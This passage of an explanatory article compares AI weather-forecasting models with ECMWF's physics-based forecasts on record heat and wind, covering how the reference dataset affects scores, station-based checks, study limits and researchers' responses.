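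Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 as the truth for every model. HRES still did better on record-breaking events, although GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This result is harder to dismiss as an effect of mismatched references, but the AI models still forecast the mean.

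HRES's advantage on wind is more robust, because it has the smallest errors on observed wind records whichever datasets are used to select the cases and measure the errors. When GraphCast and HRES both forecast record wind, however, GraphCast's error is smaller against ERA5 (0.90, versus 1.11 for HRES) and almost the same against HRES-fc0 (1.00 versus 0.98).

The ensemble results depend on the reference too. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score for record heat than both AI models 72 hours ahead, though not 84 hours ahead. The simple correction, refitted to ERA5, beat both AI models on the CRPS. But a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS in 2020 when scored against ERA5. AI models seem to reproduce local features of their training data, which improves their scores against that dataset but worsens them against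 a different one.

Weather stations provide a partly independent check because developers did not train the AI models directly on station readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. These results support the AI models' lead on heat, but WeatherNext 2's gain at 72 hours is less than half the 24% found when forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0. Some of the difference may be because a station measures one point while a forecast describes a whole grid cell.

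### Limits and the response so far

Both October studies compare ensembles mainly in 2022. Wessel and colleagues cover only heat, and Van Velthoven and colleagues cover temperature and wind on a coarse grid that smooths out local peaks. Neither study tests rainfall or tropical cyclones. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022, so these comparisons may not hold for the current system.

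The studies do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate beyond their training data, because a temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another, and a global model may have learned from similar weather elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, but show that any such limits do not yet make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics ensemble. They suggest testing this more directly by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

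Zhang and colleagues had already written that probabilistic AI models probably face similar problems because they learn from the same historical data. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the study's authors, accepted that models producing several possible futures are more likely to capture a record. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the team, described the three tested models as an older generation. By June, the team was testing probabilistic models and still suspected similar limits, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). The team does not appear to have published a reply to the October studies.

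They advised keeping physics-based models running alongside AI. There is still reason to do so after the October results, because WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 start their forecasts from ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, which a physics-based system produces.
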